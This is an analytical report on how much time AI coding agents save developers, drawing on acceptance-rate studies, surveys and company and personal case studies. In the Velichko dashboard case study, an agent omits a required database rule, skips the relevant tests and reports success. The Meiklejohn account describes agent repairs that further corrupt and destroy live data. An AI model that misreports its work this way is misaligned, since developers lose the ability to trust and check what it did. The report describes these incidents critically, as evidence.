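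*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of pull requests written with Claude Code, compared with 91.0% of comparable human ones. There was no significant difference in how often the two groups needed revision.

The type of change makes a large difference, according to *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026).

| Type of change by an agent | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Chores, such as updating dependencies | 84.0% |
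| Documentation | 82.1% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports the same order for most agents, whose changes to documentation, build settings and automated-testing settings were accepted more often than their features and fixes. Codex was an exception, with more than 80% of its features and fixes accepted. Bug fixes by the other agents did worse, and *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers closed 46% of 3,225 fixes from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude without merging them.

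The results for mobile apps are less consistent. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) found that Android projects accepted every translation and regional-settings change, 88% of interface changes and 75% of fixes. These rates were all higher than those for features, restructuring and build settings. On iOS, the type of change made little difference. The high Android rate for interface changes fits the claim about standard screens, but the category can include anything from a new icon to a whole page.

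Size probably explains part of the pattern. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites research in which larger changes were less likely to be merged, and chores and documentation fixes tend to be small. The same research found that many rejections had little to do with the code. Some pull requests duplicated other work, and in other cases the reviewer never came back.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* notes that maintainers may also be less strict about documentation. A wrong sentence in a manual rarely stops a program from running. If maintainers are less strict, the high acceptance rate would reflect lenient review as well as good work. They can be lenient with tests too, since a suite that passes is easy to approve even if it is over-mocked.

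The person who accepts a change is sometimes the one who asked for it, and is then likely to be more forgiving than a stranger. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, examined 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 and found that a single person usually oversaw the agent's work. The typical project had only one or two such pull requests in the three months, so a few projects that use agents heavily can strongly influence the overall rates.

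It is less clear whether developers gave agents the easy tasks. Suppose a maintainer has twenty documentation errors to fix and twenty features to build. She gives the agent all the errors but only the five features that look simple. The agent's acceptance rate for features is then higher than it would be for all twenty, while its rate for documentation is about right. This kind of selection would make the recorded gap between routine and difficult work smaller than the real one, while lenient review of documentation would make it larger. The studies don't show which distortion is greater.

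They also need a human baseline for each type. If maintainers accept nearly all documentation changes written by people but far fewer features, much of the gap between types is not due to AI. The 91.0% acceptance rate for human pull requests combines all types, so it can't be used to check this.

Even so, the acceptance rates are useful for deciding what to delegate, because a rejected change wastes the time someone spent reviewing it. Suppose two changes would each take 20 minutes by hand, and the developer writes the code herself whenever the agent's version fails. If a documentation fix takes 5 minutes to request and check and has an 82% chance of acceptance, she spends about 9 minutes on it on average (5 + 0.18 × 20). If a performance improvement takes 15 minutes to request and check and has a 55% chance, she spends about 24 minutes on average (15 + 0.45 × 20), which is longer than writing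 it by hand.

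## What developers say in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews can help explain why developers give work to an agent, whereas acceptance rates show only which AI-written changes pass review. Many surveys and interviews also include questions about hours saved, but those answers are much less reliable.

### Which jobs developers hand over

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs one of the largest surveys. Its *Developer Survey 2026* received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and 14,304 people answered the question about trust in AI output at work.

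| How far people trust AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

The most common answer is consistent with the idea that routine work suits AI because it is easy to check. But the question was about trust, so the answer doesn't show whether AI saves time. A developer can trust a draft she can verify and still spend as long verifying it as she would have spent writing it.

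Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and gets 87%, compared with 31% a year earlier. The 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks, and many of them might have answered no to a plainer question. A 56-point rise in one year suggests that the answer options changed as well as people's opinions.

Developers' most common uses of AI are generating code in familiar areas (67%) and debugging (61%), according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live systems that customers or staff depend on. That caution makes sense because a bad command on a live database can be hard to undo.

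The preference for familiar areas is more surprising, since METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed developers down most on the kinds of task they knew well. Developers may prefer these areas because they can spot mistakes there, even if they save little time. "Familiar" might also mean a language the developer knows rather than a project she has maintained for years. In either case, familiar work isn't necessarily routine, because familiar code can need difficult changes.

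### Tests and changes to existing code

Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, asked developers where they use AI and where they find it effective. *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* describes more than 1,100 responses from October 2025. The task ratings below come from ADMIN's *Sonar Survey Shows How Developers Rank AI's Effectiveness*. The last column is the product of the other two.

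| Task | Use AI for it | Find it effective | Use it and find it effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documentation | 74% | 74% | 55% |
| "Vibe coding" (describing software and letting AI write it) | 48% | 62% | 30% |
| Generating tests | 75% | 59% | 44% |
| Code review | 55% | 47% | 26% |
| Debugging | 65% | 44% | 29% |
| Adding to or changing existing code | 76% | 42% | 32% |

The last column is based on the assumption that only people who use AI for a task rated its effectiveness for that task. This is likely, because 62% called vibe coding effective but only 48% do it.

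Almost equal numbers of developers use AI for tests and for changes to existing code, yet the ratings differ by 17 points. With this many respondents, a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. It supports part of the claim about routine work, but the two categories are broad. Changes to existing code include both adding a filter to a list of bookings and redesigning a payment system, so the 42% rating is weak evidence about small, conventional changes. The rating for tests is limited because developers can only judge the problems they notice, and a test that treats a fault as correct behaviour is easy to miss because it passes.

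Sonar has a commercial reason to emphasise how hard AI code is to check. It reports that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but a careful developer wouldn't fully trust a colleague's code either. A more useful figure is that only 48% always check AI-assisted code before committing it. Sonar's commercial interest is less likely to explain the ranking of tasks, since it has no obvious reason to want tests to score higher than debugging. But it recruited some respondents from its own user community, and they may care more about code quality than most developers.

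Developers use AI for important software as well as minor tools. In the same survey, 83% used it for non-critical internal software, 73% for customer-facing applications, and 58% for business-critical services. Code that is routine to write, such as an endpoint in a payroll system, can still cause serious problems if it is wrong.

### The reasons developers give

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, interviewed eight developers and three managers at the bank BNY about GitHub Copilot. Their study did not cover agents. Interviewees called tests and documentation "boilerplate", and one developer said such a task used to take a day and now took an hour. Another warned that someone still has to think through the scenarios the tests should cover. It is unclear whether the one-hour estimate includes that work.

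Interviewees found Copilot much less helpful for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). The developer who had cut the time spent on tests and documentation to an hour said refactoring needed a lot of context and very specific instructions. A manager said that 70% to 80% of the time goes on reading code and 10% to 20% on writing it. On those figures, an assistant that wrote the changes instantly would save at most a fifth of the time unless it also shortened the reading. Agents can search a project themselves, so this limit is probably less strict now than it was for Copilot.

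In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at people who gained little. In May 2025, the IBM researchers began collecting questionnaires from 57 people at a technology company. Forty-four estimated that AI had raised their productivity by at least 25%, and the other 13 reported little or no gain. The 13 gave three main reasons.

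- The assistant could write boilerplate but not custom or complex logic.
- Its code contained errors, left out important features or ignored the project's usual practices.
- A prompt detailed enough to produce the right code took as much effort as writing the code.

All three increase the time a developer spends specifying the task or the chance of failure. For the meeting-room application, a developer could ask for the four endpoints in one sentence, but she would need several more to explain that the finance team can override other people's bookings in the last week of the quarter, unless the meeting includes a client.

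Thirteen people are too few to establish how common each complaint is, and many of the 57 were not full-time programmers (about 30% worked in finance and operations). The tools also dated from early 2025. But evidence from many more people shows the same division between boilerplate and custom logic. Vukovic and colleagues reviewed 35 earlier surveys, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that higher productivity was the most frequently mentioned benefit. They attribute this to developers finishing repetitive work and simple changes to existing code faster. Few of those surveys considered long-term maintenance, and hardly any covered agents.

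### Work that AI brought within reach

*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) analyses 331 written answers from Microsoft developers, who were asked in August 2026 what AI had made possible for them at work. Many were using agents by then.

| Main subject of the answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Familiar work, done faster | 45.0% |
| Work that was previously out of reach or not worth the effort | 36.9% |
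| New work created by AI, such as directing agents | 12.4% |
| No specific task | 5.7% |

The question was about new abilities, but the largest group described doing old work faster. One developer mentioned thorough testing in minutes. Another said they could finish two fairly large pull requests in a day, when even simple features had once taken a day or two. About a fifth of the answers described automating chores or delegating work, including boilerplate, unreliable tests and pull request descriptions.

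Some answers in the second group also concern routine software, but they come from developers who previously couldn't write it. One had never had time to learn React, a popular framework for building screens, and now contributed to front-end work. Another had worked only on back ends and now handled features from end to end. A standard form is boilerplate to a front-end specialist, but a back-end developer who needed one might have had to wait days for the specialist to be free. AI can remove this wait, a benefit that a timed experiment on a single task would not measure. However, the back-end developer is less likely than the specialist to notice if the form doesn't work with a keyboard.

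Agents make time savings harder to define. Several developers gave low-priority tasks to an agent and attended meetings or did other work while it ran. One said that a task might not finish any sooner this way, but that more tasks got done in the same period. If an agent takes two hours to build a screen that a developer could build in one, and she spends ten minutes writing the request and checking the result, she saves 50 minutes of work even though the screen takes longer to finish.

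The 45% is a share of answers and doesn't show how many developers became faster. The question asked developers to name gains, so they had no reason to mention losses. Choudhuri and colleagues invited 4,000 developers and received 355 responses (8.9%), and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. Of the respondents in the analysis, 89.1% said AI helped them "a lot" or "quite a bit". Microsoft also sells AI coding tools and gives its staff unusually good access to them.

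### An hour a week or more than ten

Of the 2,989 engineers who answered the BNY study's survey questions about Copilot, 86% were satisfied with the tool, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Chen and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.34) between satisfaction and reported time savings. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied despite saving half an hour or less, while more than 100 who saved over two hours were neutral or dissatisfied. In interviews, developers said they liked not having to interrupt colleagues or search the web for help, which may matter more to them than the time saved.

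These small savings are hard to reconcile with the developer who cut a day's tests and documentation to an hour. Doing that once a week would save about seven hours, far more than most of his colleagues reported. Perhaps such tasks are rare, his estimate is optimistic, or his work is unusually well suited to AI assistants. His example is not a sound basis for estimating savings across a whole company.

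Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira, got very different answers. For its report *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), a research firm surveyed 1,750 developers and 1,750 managers in March 2025. The developers estimated how much time generative AI saved them each week.

| Hours saved per week | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 | 1% |
| 4 to 10 | 31% |
| 11 to 20 | 46% |
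| 21 to 30 | 19% |
| More than 30 | 3% |

The last three rows add up to the headline figure of 68%. The results differ from BNY's partly because Atlassian asked about all AI tools and all kinds of work, including searching for information and writing documents. The answer options may also have contributed. Someone who saved three hours a week would have chosen BNY's highest option, "2+ hours", but Atlassian's lowest, less than four hours. People who have never counted their hours may also assume that the middle option, 11 to 20 hours in Atlassian's survey, is normal.

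The 68% of developers who reported saving more than ten hours a week cannot have been describing time saved on coding alone. Atlassian's report cites a survey in which developers spent 16% of their time writing code. That is 6.4 hours in a 40-hour week, so even a tool that wrote all the code instantly could not save ten hours. Similarly, 70% of managers said their teams saved more than ten hours a week, but they were guessing about other people's work.

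### The fall from 68% to 26%

A year later, the share of developers saving at least ten hours a week had dropped to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) reports 25%. Taken literally, the two surveys suggest that AI tools became much less useful over that year, even though the tools improved a great deal.

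| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,750 | More than 1,100 |
| Managers or leaders | 1,750 | Just over 400 |
| Countries | Australia, France, Germany, India, the UK and the US | Described only as global |
| Saving that counts towards the headline | More than 10 hours a week | 10 hours a week or more |
| Share of developers | 68% | 25% or 26% |

The drop of more than 40 points is too large to be due to chance, since random samples of these sizes would give each percentage a margin of error of about 2 or 3 points. The small difference in the threshold can't explain it either, because counting people who saved exactly ten hours would raise the 2026 figure.

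A change in who answered is harder to rule out. The 2025 survey recruited people by email in six countries, and such an online panel may attract people who differ from the average developer. If the 2026 survey recruited differently, its respondents might have been less enthusiastic from the start. The two surveys questioned different groups of people, so the results can't show that any individual developer's savings shrank.

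The question may also have changed. In 2025 it covered manual tasks across the whole working week. If the 2026 version emphasised coding, far fewer people could truthfully have claimed to save ten hours, but Inside IT doesn't give the new wording. Atlassian has changed this question before. In 2024 it asked how helpful AI was for productivity, from "not at all" to "extremely". The 2025 report nevertheless presents its figure in hours as a large increase on the 2024 answers. It says that only 38% of developers reported any time saving in 2024, but 38% is the share who found AI at least moderately helpful. Another 32% found it slightly helpful.

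Developers' estimates of the time AI saves them can fall because their expectations rise, even when the same people answer the same question. In 2025 a developer might have compared her week with one before she had AI. By 2026 she might be comparing it with last month, when she already had an agent. DX's *The AI efficiency plateau* suggests this explanation, among others. DX, a developer-survey company owned by Atlassian, tracked these estimates at more than 500 companies from May 2025 to April 2026. Of the developers who reached the highest band, six or more hours saved a week, 66.1% later reported less.

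Although DX followed individuals, this figure is weak evidence of a general decline, because people selected when their estimates are high are likely to give lower ones later, even if the average never changes. For example, a developer whose estimates vary between three and seven hours with no trend will probably report less after a quarter in which she says seven. Meanwhile, 31.4% of those who started in the lowest band, under four hours, later reached the highest. Without the average for each quarter, the two percentages can't show whether reported savings fell overall.

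DX proposes two other causes that would be real changes. Developers may automate the simple, frequent tasks first and then struggle to find more work that suits AI, or review and coordination may take up the time saved on coding. The first would probably make the hours saved level off rather than fall, because an agent that writes the standard endpoints keeps saving that time every week.

In Atlassian's 2026 survey, 65% of developers reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code, and Chen and Stratton also found longer reviews in company records. InfoQ reports that engineering leaders spend more time than developers managing and correcting AI output, and that only 28% of developers noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI. Inside IT says 72% agreed that friction had increased, but that figure may include people who noticed no change, because the two percentages add up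 to 100.

However, 87% of those surveyed in 2026 agreed that AI helps them write and ship code faster, and METR believes that the time saving probably grew between early 2025 and early 2026. Review would have had to take up a very large amount of time to cut a typical saving of 11 to 20 hours to less than ten. More plausibly, the 2025 figure was far too high and the new survey measured something slightly different. Reported savings did fall, but this is weak evidence that developers now save less time.

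### Why reported hours mislead

Even developers with no reason to exaggerate find it difficult to estimate how many hours an assistant saves them in a week. They rarely note when each task began and ended, and they remember a dramatic success more easily than many small corrections. Those who work in short bursts between meetings may not know how long a task took.

A developer who built a booking form once, with AI, has to guess how long it would have taken by hand, even if she remembers the work perfectly. METR's participants made that estimate for tasks they had just finished and got the direction of the effect wrong. A weekly total adds up many such guesses. If she overestimates the time by hand by a quarter on every task, ten hours of manual work will look to her like 12.5. If she spent eight hours on those tasks with AI, she will report saving 4.5 hours instead of two.

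Estimates of time saved are most distorted when they include extra work that would not otherwise have been done. One Microsoft developer had to make tedious updates on web pages that offered no way to automate them. With AI, he wrote a script for the job in an hour and said it saved him 80 hours of manual work. He also said he would never have spent those 80 hours, and that writing the script by hand would have taken about 30, too long to be worthwhile.

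| What the hour with AI is compared with | Hours saved |
|---|---|
| Making the updates by hand | 79 |
| Writing the script without AI | 29 |
| What he would actually have done, which is nothing | −1 |

All of these figures are correct. The first two compare ways of reaching the same result, and the last measures the effect on his working week, in which he had an hour less for other things. In return, the company got updates that nobody would otherwise have made. Whether the hour was well spent depends on how much the updates were worth, which an estimate of hours doesn't measure.

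The same thing can happen on a small scale with CRUD work. Suppose a developer uses an agent to finish four endpoints in half an hour each instead of an hour. She also uses it to build an admin dashboard that nobody had asked for, which takes one hour instead of six. If a survey asks how much time AI saved, she can truthfully answer seven hours, two on the endpoints and five on the dashboard. But she has gained only one free hour, because she spent half of the time saved on the endpoints building the dashboard.

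Surveying only the developers who wrote the code also leaves out the work it creates for other people. If a colleague spends 45 minutes reviewing the dashboard, the developer's answer doesn't include that time. Asking about one recent task would avoid some of these problems, especially with added questions about what the developer would have done without AI and how long the review took. The results would still rely on the developer's guess about how long the task would have taken by hand.

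### Opinions and editor logs

JetBrains Research (2026), part of a company that makes code editors, compared developers' views of AI with two years of editor logs, which can record some of what developers forget. The logs show how much code developers write, how often they edit or undo it, when they insert code from elsewhere, and how often they return to the editor from another program.

The logs cover 800 developers, half of them AI users, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. AI users typed about 600 extra characters a month, compared with about 75 for non-users, and made about 100 more deletions. They also switched between programs more often. Developers mostly didn't notice these changes, especially the increase in editing.

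This suggests that people overlook some of the work of correcting AI drafts, which would make their estimates of time saved too high. The extra deletions could equally mean that developers try more versions when producing a draft takes no effort. The developers who used AI had also chosen to use it, and they may have been busier or on newer projects. Because the logs were anonymous, the study could not easily compare each person's answers with their behaviour. The logs also measure characters and deletions rather than hours, so they can show that developers misjudge how they work with AI, but not how far off their estimates of time saved are.

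## Accounts of single jobs

An account of a single job is easier to examine than an estimate of hours saved per week, because the writer usually describes the steps, the mistakes and the work left to people. Most of these accounts also claim that AI saved time, but very few of the writers measured how long the job would have taken without it, so their baseline needs as much scrutiny as the time they spent.

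### Replacing a test library

Airbnb wanted to move nearly 3,500 test files from Enzyme, an ageing library for testing React screens, to React Testing Library. Search-and-replace would not work because Enzyme tests check the inside of a component, while React Testing Library tests check the page a user would see. Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* describes the pipeline Airbnb built for the job in 2024.

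1. A model rewrote each file for the new library.
2. The pipeline ran the tests and then the checks on style and data types. After a failure, it sent the error and the latest version of the file back to the model. Most files of simple or medium complexity passed within ten attempts.
3. For harder files, engineers expanded the prompt with up to 50 related files, including good tests from the same project.
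4. Engineers looked for problems that the remaining files had in common, adjusted the prompts or scripts on a sample of five to ten files, and ran everything again.

The first bulk run completed 75% of the files in four hours. Four days of adjusting and rerunning raised that to 97%, and engineers finished the last hundred or so files by hand in another week. The whole job took six weeks, compared with an estimated 1.5 years by hand. Building the pipeline presumably took most of the six weeks.

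The old tests already contained the expected results, so the model did not have to work out the right answers, which removes much of the oracle problem. A converted test can still pass while checking less than the original, as happened when agents translated C++ tests into Rust. Covey-Brandt says the migration preserved the tests' intent and overall coverage, but he gives no mutation scores.

Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) describes the same migration with a much stronger tool. Engineers gave OpenAI's Codex a five-sentence prompt and ran up to four agents at a time, each on a different directory, through the day and overnight. The engineers checked progress every morning and evening. An engineer reviewed every proposed change, according to OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026). The job took about a week and a half of engineering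 time and $12,000 in model and infrastructure costs. More elaborate setups, such as a longer prompt or a running file of notes, mostly made the results worse.

The short prompt worked partly because Asana had already moved about a quarter of its 4,000 or so files and improved its test helpers, so the agents had plenty of examples to copy. The agents also followed bad advice from some internal documents that still recommended Enzyme.

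Slack's experience with the same two libraries shows why a conversion rate is a poor measure of time saved. Its 2024 tool, which combined a model with fixed rewriting rules, had a conversion rate of 80%. The tool saved at least 22% of 10,000 hours, according to InfoQ's *Slack Combines ASTs with Large Language Models* (2024).

### Generating new tests at Uber

Writing tests for code that has none is harder, since there are no earlier tests to work from. *Automated Software Test Generation at Industry Scale Using a Multi-Agent Architecture* (Rastenis, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCover, which Uber gradually released to all its engineers between September 2024 and September 2025. One agent lists the behaviours to test and measures existing coverage. Other agents write candidate tests, run them, check them against Uber's conventions and repair the failures. AutoCover keeps a test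 only if it passes and covers new lines or a new scenario.

In the code editor, AutoCover starts five minutes after the developer last saves a file and offers the tests as comments, which the developer can insert or dismiss. It can also work through old code unattended and send the results to the team responsible for review.

About 20% of the tool's attempts in Java produced a usable test, compared with 40% in Go and 80% in Python. Developers accepted about 44% of the usable tests offered in the editor. If that rate were the same in every language, 100 attempts would yield about 9 accepted tests in Java, 18 in Go and 35 in Python. Failed attempts mainly use computing time, but developers still have to read the tests they reject. In a survey of 29 users, the most common request was for tests that matched the project's style. Others complained that the tests were too long or took too long to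 generate.

AutoCover, a test-generation system, now writes about 11% of the new tests added to Uber's code. A company starting today might not need to build such a system, judging by a comparison on nine pieces of Uber's Go code.

| Median line coverage | After 10 minutes | After 30 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCover | 93.2% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Cursor 0.46.8, the earliest version tested | 0% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
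| Cursor 2.3 | 0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Claude Code 2.0.75 | 0% | 90.4% | 100% |

General-purpose agents later nearly matched AutoCover's coverage but remained slower. Experts compared the quality of AutoCover's tests only with that of tests from the oldest version of Cursor, so it is unclear whether AutoCover's advantage in quality has lasted.

The best-known figure for AutoCover is a saving of 21,000 developer hours, which appears in the title of a recorded talk, LangChain's *How Uber Built AI Agents That Save 21,000 Developer Hours with LangGraph* (2025). Uber calculated the hours from a rise of about 10% in test coverage rather than timing them, according to ZenML's *AI-Powered Developer Tools for Code Quality and Test Generation* (2025). The conference abstract of the AutoCover paper suggests how such a conversion might work. In it, engineers reported a median of four minutes to produce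 one covered line, and at that rate 21,000 hours would equal 315,000 lines. The full paper includes neither the 21,000 hours nor the four-minute median.

### A dashboard that was "just CRUD"

Ivan Velichko runs iximiuz Labs, a site with programming tutorials and practice environments. In early 2026 he used Claude Code to add a public profile page for each author and an internal dashboard where authors could edit their details. The public page took a couple of prompts and about 30 minutes. He expected the dashboard to be simple too, because it seemed to be "just CRUD".

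Velichko described in detail what authors should be able to do and left the implementation to the agent. It produced about 2,000 lines of code that worked but had a dozen or so faults. One would have let a malicious author enter a profile link that ran a script in a visitor's browser. Velichko had also asked for unique nicknames, which required a new database rule. The rule would have failed on the existing records because their names were all empty. The agent left the rule out, skipped the relevant tests and reported success.

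Velichko then listed every fault in one long prompt, and the agent fixed almost none of them properly. He discarded the change and started again, giving explicit instructions for one issue at a time, which worked well. The two pages took two full working days. He estimated that they would have taken at least a week by hand.

The visible page was therefore quick to build, while existing data and unstated security requirements took most of the time. In Velichko's next job, redesigning one catalogue page took a full day of back-and-forth, but the agent then applied the same design to five other catalogues in 30 minutes. He thinks those five would have taken him another day by hand.

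### A wedding site and a social app

In *Updating a side project with AI in 275 commits*, Hoyt (2026) describes turning his wedding gift registry into a website builder. Couples can add and reorder pages, upload photos and list gifts for guests to cross off. Hoyt, an experienced web developer, wrote the first version of the server and several other parts himself so that the agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, would have code to imitate. He then requested one feature at a time, reviewed the code and tried the feature in a browser. Small features took 10 to 15 minutes and larger ones an hour or two.

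Hoyt finished in about ten full days and guessed that the work would have taken three times as long without AI. The agent did best at moving the old gift registry to the new design, which it got almost right on the first attempt. Hoyt reviewed the application code fairly carefully, but by the end he was only skimming the tests.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *I Built a Social App in a Week with Claude Code*, took a much less careful approach. Working from an iPad in bed, he had a working app with a login, a feed and posting within a few hours. After six days he had iPhone and Android versions that his friends could test. But some forms showed a success message without saving anything, the same fault that Lu and colleagues found in generated websites. On the day he invited most of his friends, a database migration corrupted the dates and times on live data. Each repair he asked the agent to make caused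 more damage, and he permanently lost some of the data.

Meiklejohn had worked on databases for years and understood the danger, but he typically replied within 29 seconds and hardly read the output. According to an automated report from Anthropic, only 2 of his 27 sessions fully achieved their aim. Quality improved after he wrote down rules, such as testing each new endpoint before connecting a screen to it. His account shows that a small app can be built in a week, but he doesn't estimate how long it would have taken by hand, so the time saved is unknown.

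Comparing the two projects suggests that reviewing each change helps, though Hoyt also had a newer model and an existing application to build on. Experience also affects what a developer notices. In *An experiment in vibe coding*, Lawson (2025) found that the app he was building for his wife used generic page elements as buttons, which can make a page hard to use with a keyboard or screen reader. When he asked Claude to correct this, it added labels where none were needed. Someone without his knowledge of accessibility would probably have missed both problems.

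### Tests and web standards in jsdom

Domenic Denicola has maintained jsdom since 2012 and was one of the 16 developers in METR's 2025 trial, in which AI made tasks take longer. He worked on 19 tasks and could use AI on nine of them, mostly through Cursor's agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The agent did best at writing repetitive tests. Once the developer had refined his prompt, it sometimes wrote three or four in a row that needed no changes, but then it would go wrong and he would have to restart the session. It also ignored conventions visible in neighbouring files, such as linking each test to the bug it covered. He could have accepted this in a throwaway project, but in a codebase of a million lines he had to keep correcting the agent. He found repetitive tasks more engaging with AI, though he did not think they went faster.

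The models had a different problem with web standards: they relied on what they had learned from older versions. Denicola had expected them to follow the standards easily, because standards specify behaviour almost as precisely as code. Gemini kept adding a named constant because older rules had one, although the current standard does not. Familiarity with similar code, one of the reasons routine work might suit AI, is a disadvantage when the correct answer differs slightly from the usual pattern.

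Better instructions might have prevented some of this, but Denicola judged them not worth writing for nine tasks. Airbnb could spread the work of building its pipeline over thousands of files.

### What the successful jobs have in common

The largest savings came from repeating an existing pattern. Velichko's last five catalogues and Hoyt's gift registry both had a working version to copy. So did a voice-input feature that an engineer at Notion, a note-taking company, built for the web in three or four hours. According to OpenAI, Codex analyzed the company's mobile version of the feature before writing the web version.

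An automatic check let the agents correct many of their own mistakes. At Airbnb and Asana, a file was finished when it passed its tests and no longer used Enzyme. Meiklejohn's worst sessions involved visual faults or changing data, where the agent had no such check.

Being able to test the result is not always enough. Velichko also asked Claude Code to add support for Google's file storage service, and he had fast, thorough tests for the result. Claude Code and Codex both failed after hours of work, and ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that one of the requirements was impossible. Velichko had no experience with the service, so he could not easily tell that the tools were wrong. He lost a full day before finding a sequence of smaller steps that worked. He thinks someone who knew the service could have finished in under an hour with an agent.

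People who know the code can also define the task and reject a bad solution early. A Salesforce team managed without much of that knowledge when it had to raise test coverage of inherited code to 80%. *How Cursor AI Cut Legacy Code Coverage Time by 85%* (Singh, Mehta and Ho) reports that Cursor at first changed hundreds of files at once, and engineers had to undo all the changes. They then worked on one class at a time and used templates for similar files.

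For those similar files, the team produced 180,000 lines in 12 days. The team says engineers reviewed all the generated code, though 15,000 lines a day is a lot to read carefully. The tests did expose a fault in a health check, which raised an alarm only if both databases were down, when it should have raised one if either was down.

### Where the comparison figures come from

| Job | With AI | Without AI | Source of the figure without AI |
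|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb's test migration | 6 weeks | 1.5 years | The company's estimate |
| Asana's test migration | 1.5 weeks, plus $12,000 | $6 million of engineering time | Estimated time per file, multiplied up |
| Salesforce's tests, per repository | 4 engineer days | 26 engineer days | Manual work, which most other teams had done |
| Velichko's profile page and dashboard | 2 days | At least a week | His own estimate |
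| Hoyt's wedding site | 10 days | About 30 days | His own guess afterwards |

Only the Salesforce figure refers to work that people did by hand. But other teams did that work, on different code, and the article doesn't explain how they recorded their time.

Asana's comparison is the weakest. For *We need to talk about migrations with AI*, Gergely Orosz (2026) asked the company how it had arrived at its numbers. The five years in the headline was how long the migration would probably have taken as a low-priority job that teams did when they had time, not five years of continuous work. For the $6 million, Asana made a generous estimate of the time needed for one file, multiplied it by more than 3,000 files, and added the cost of removing the old library. It did not account for how much faster people get with practice.

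Airbnb's estimate for the same kind of job is much lower per file. At 1,840 working hours a year, its 1.5 years for 3,500 files is about 47 minutes per file. Asana's $6 million would pay for 20 years of work at $300,000 per engineer per year, or about 12 hours per file. Asana says its figure also includes better coverage and repairs to poor tests, but a fifteenfold difference is hard to explain that way. At Airbnb's rate, one engineer would have needed about 15 months for Asana's files. That is still much longer than a week and a half, so Asana almost certainly saved a lot of time, though probably far less than 20 years' worth.

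Smaller savings are more sensitive to a wrong estimate. If Airbnb's estimate and Hoyt's guess were both double the true figure, Airbnb's pipeline still did nine months of work in six weeks, but Hoyt saved five days instead of twenty. Denicola's records show how large such errors can be on individual tasks, even for someone who has known the code for more than a decade.

| Task in jsdom | AI allowed | Estimated time | Actual time |
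|---|---|---|---|
| Making slow tests faster | Yes | 30 minutes | 4 hours 7 minutes |
| Writing many tests | Yes | 1 hour | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| Fixing a bug | No | 20 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Changing project infrastructure | No | 1 hour | 1 hour 30 minutes |

Denicola himself points out that AI did not necessarily cause the two overruns on tasks where he used it, because those tasks might have taken even longer by hand. Random errors like these in estimating manual work partly cancel out over a long project, but a consistent tendency to overestimate it does not.

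Some accounts use prices instead of estimates of time. In *AI is getting ridiculously productive*, a developer compares an AI-written overhaul of an eight-year-old back end with quotes of $100,000 to $175,000 for the same project. A contractor's quote includes profit and time to learn the code, so it may be well above what the work would have cost in-house. A fee that a company already pays is a more reliable basis for comparison. Bratton, in *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce*, reports that a property manager with about 55 employees saved around $100,000 a year by replacing Salesforce's customer database. The full saving also depends on what the firm spends to build and maintain the replacement.

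### Tools that nobody would have built by hand

Some jobs would never have been done without AI, such as a script that a Microsoft developer credited with saving 80 hours. Anthropic's engineers put 27% of their AI-assisted work in this category, according to O'Reilly.

Kucera (2026), in *The Dashboard Graveyard*, describes about ten projects that he started with AI tools over six months and then abandoned. Most were dashboards for managing other AI tools. Three tracked what those tools cost him, which he says he could have done with a spreadsheet that took twenty minutes to set up. He usually lost interest before finishing, and the upkeep of a web application put him off. The only thing he still uses began as a recipe website. He never finished the site and replaced it with a short file of instructions for an AI assistant, which suggests meals that fit his medical diet.

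### Which jobs people write about

Kucera's account is unusual because people seldom write about projects they abandon. If ten teams try an agent on a large job and only the three with good results write about it, readers see only successes. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish. Asana wrote its account as part of a partnership with OpenAI, which then published its own version. LangChain released the talk about Uber because AutoCover uses its software. These accounts can show that a large saving is possible, but not how often one occurs.

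Retelling can add to the bias. Orosz writes that AI made it practical for Uber to move 600,000 Java tests to a newer version of the JUnit library, and that two engineers finished the job in four months. But Mishra and Vejju (2026), in *How Uber Executed A JUnit Migration at Massive Scale*, report that their team's attempt to use generative AI on several test files at once was "unsuccessful". The team instead migrated more than 75,000 test classes with OpenRewrite, a tool that applies fixed rules to code, and used AI only to help investigate failures.
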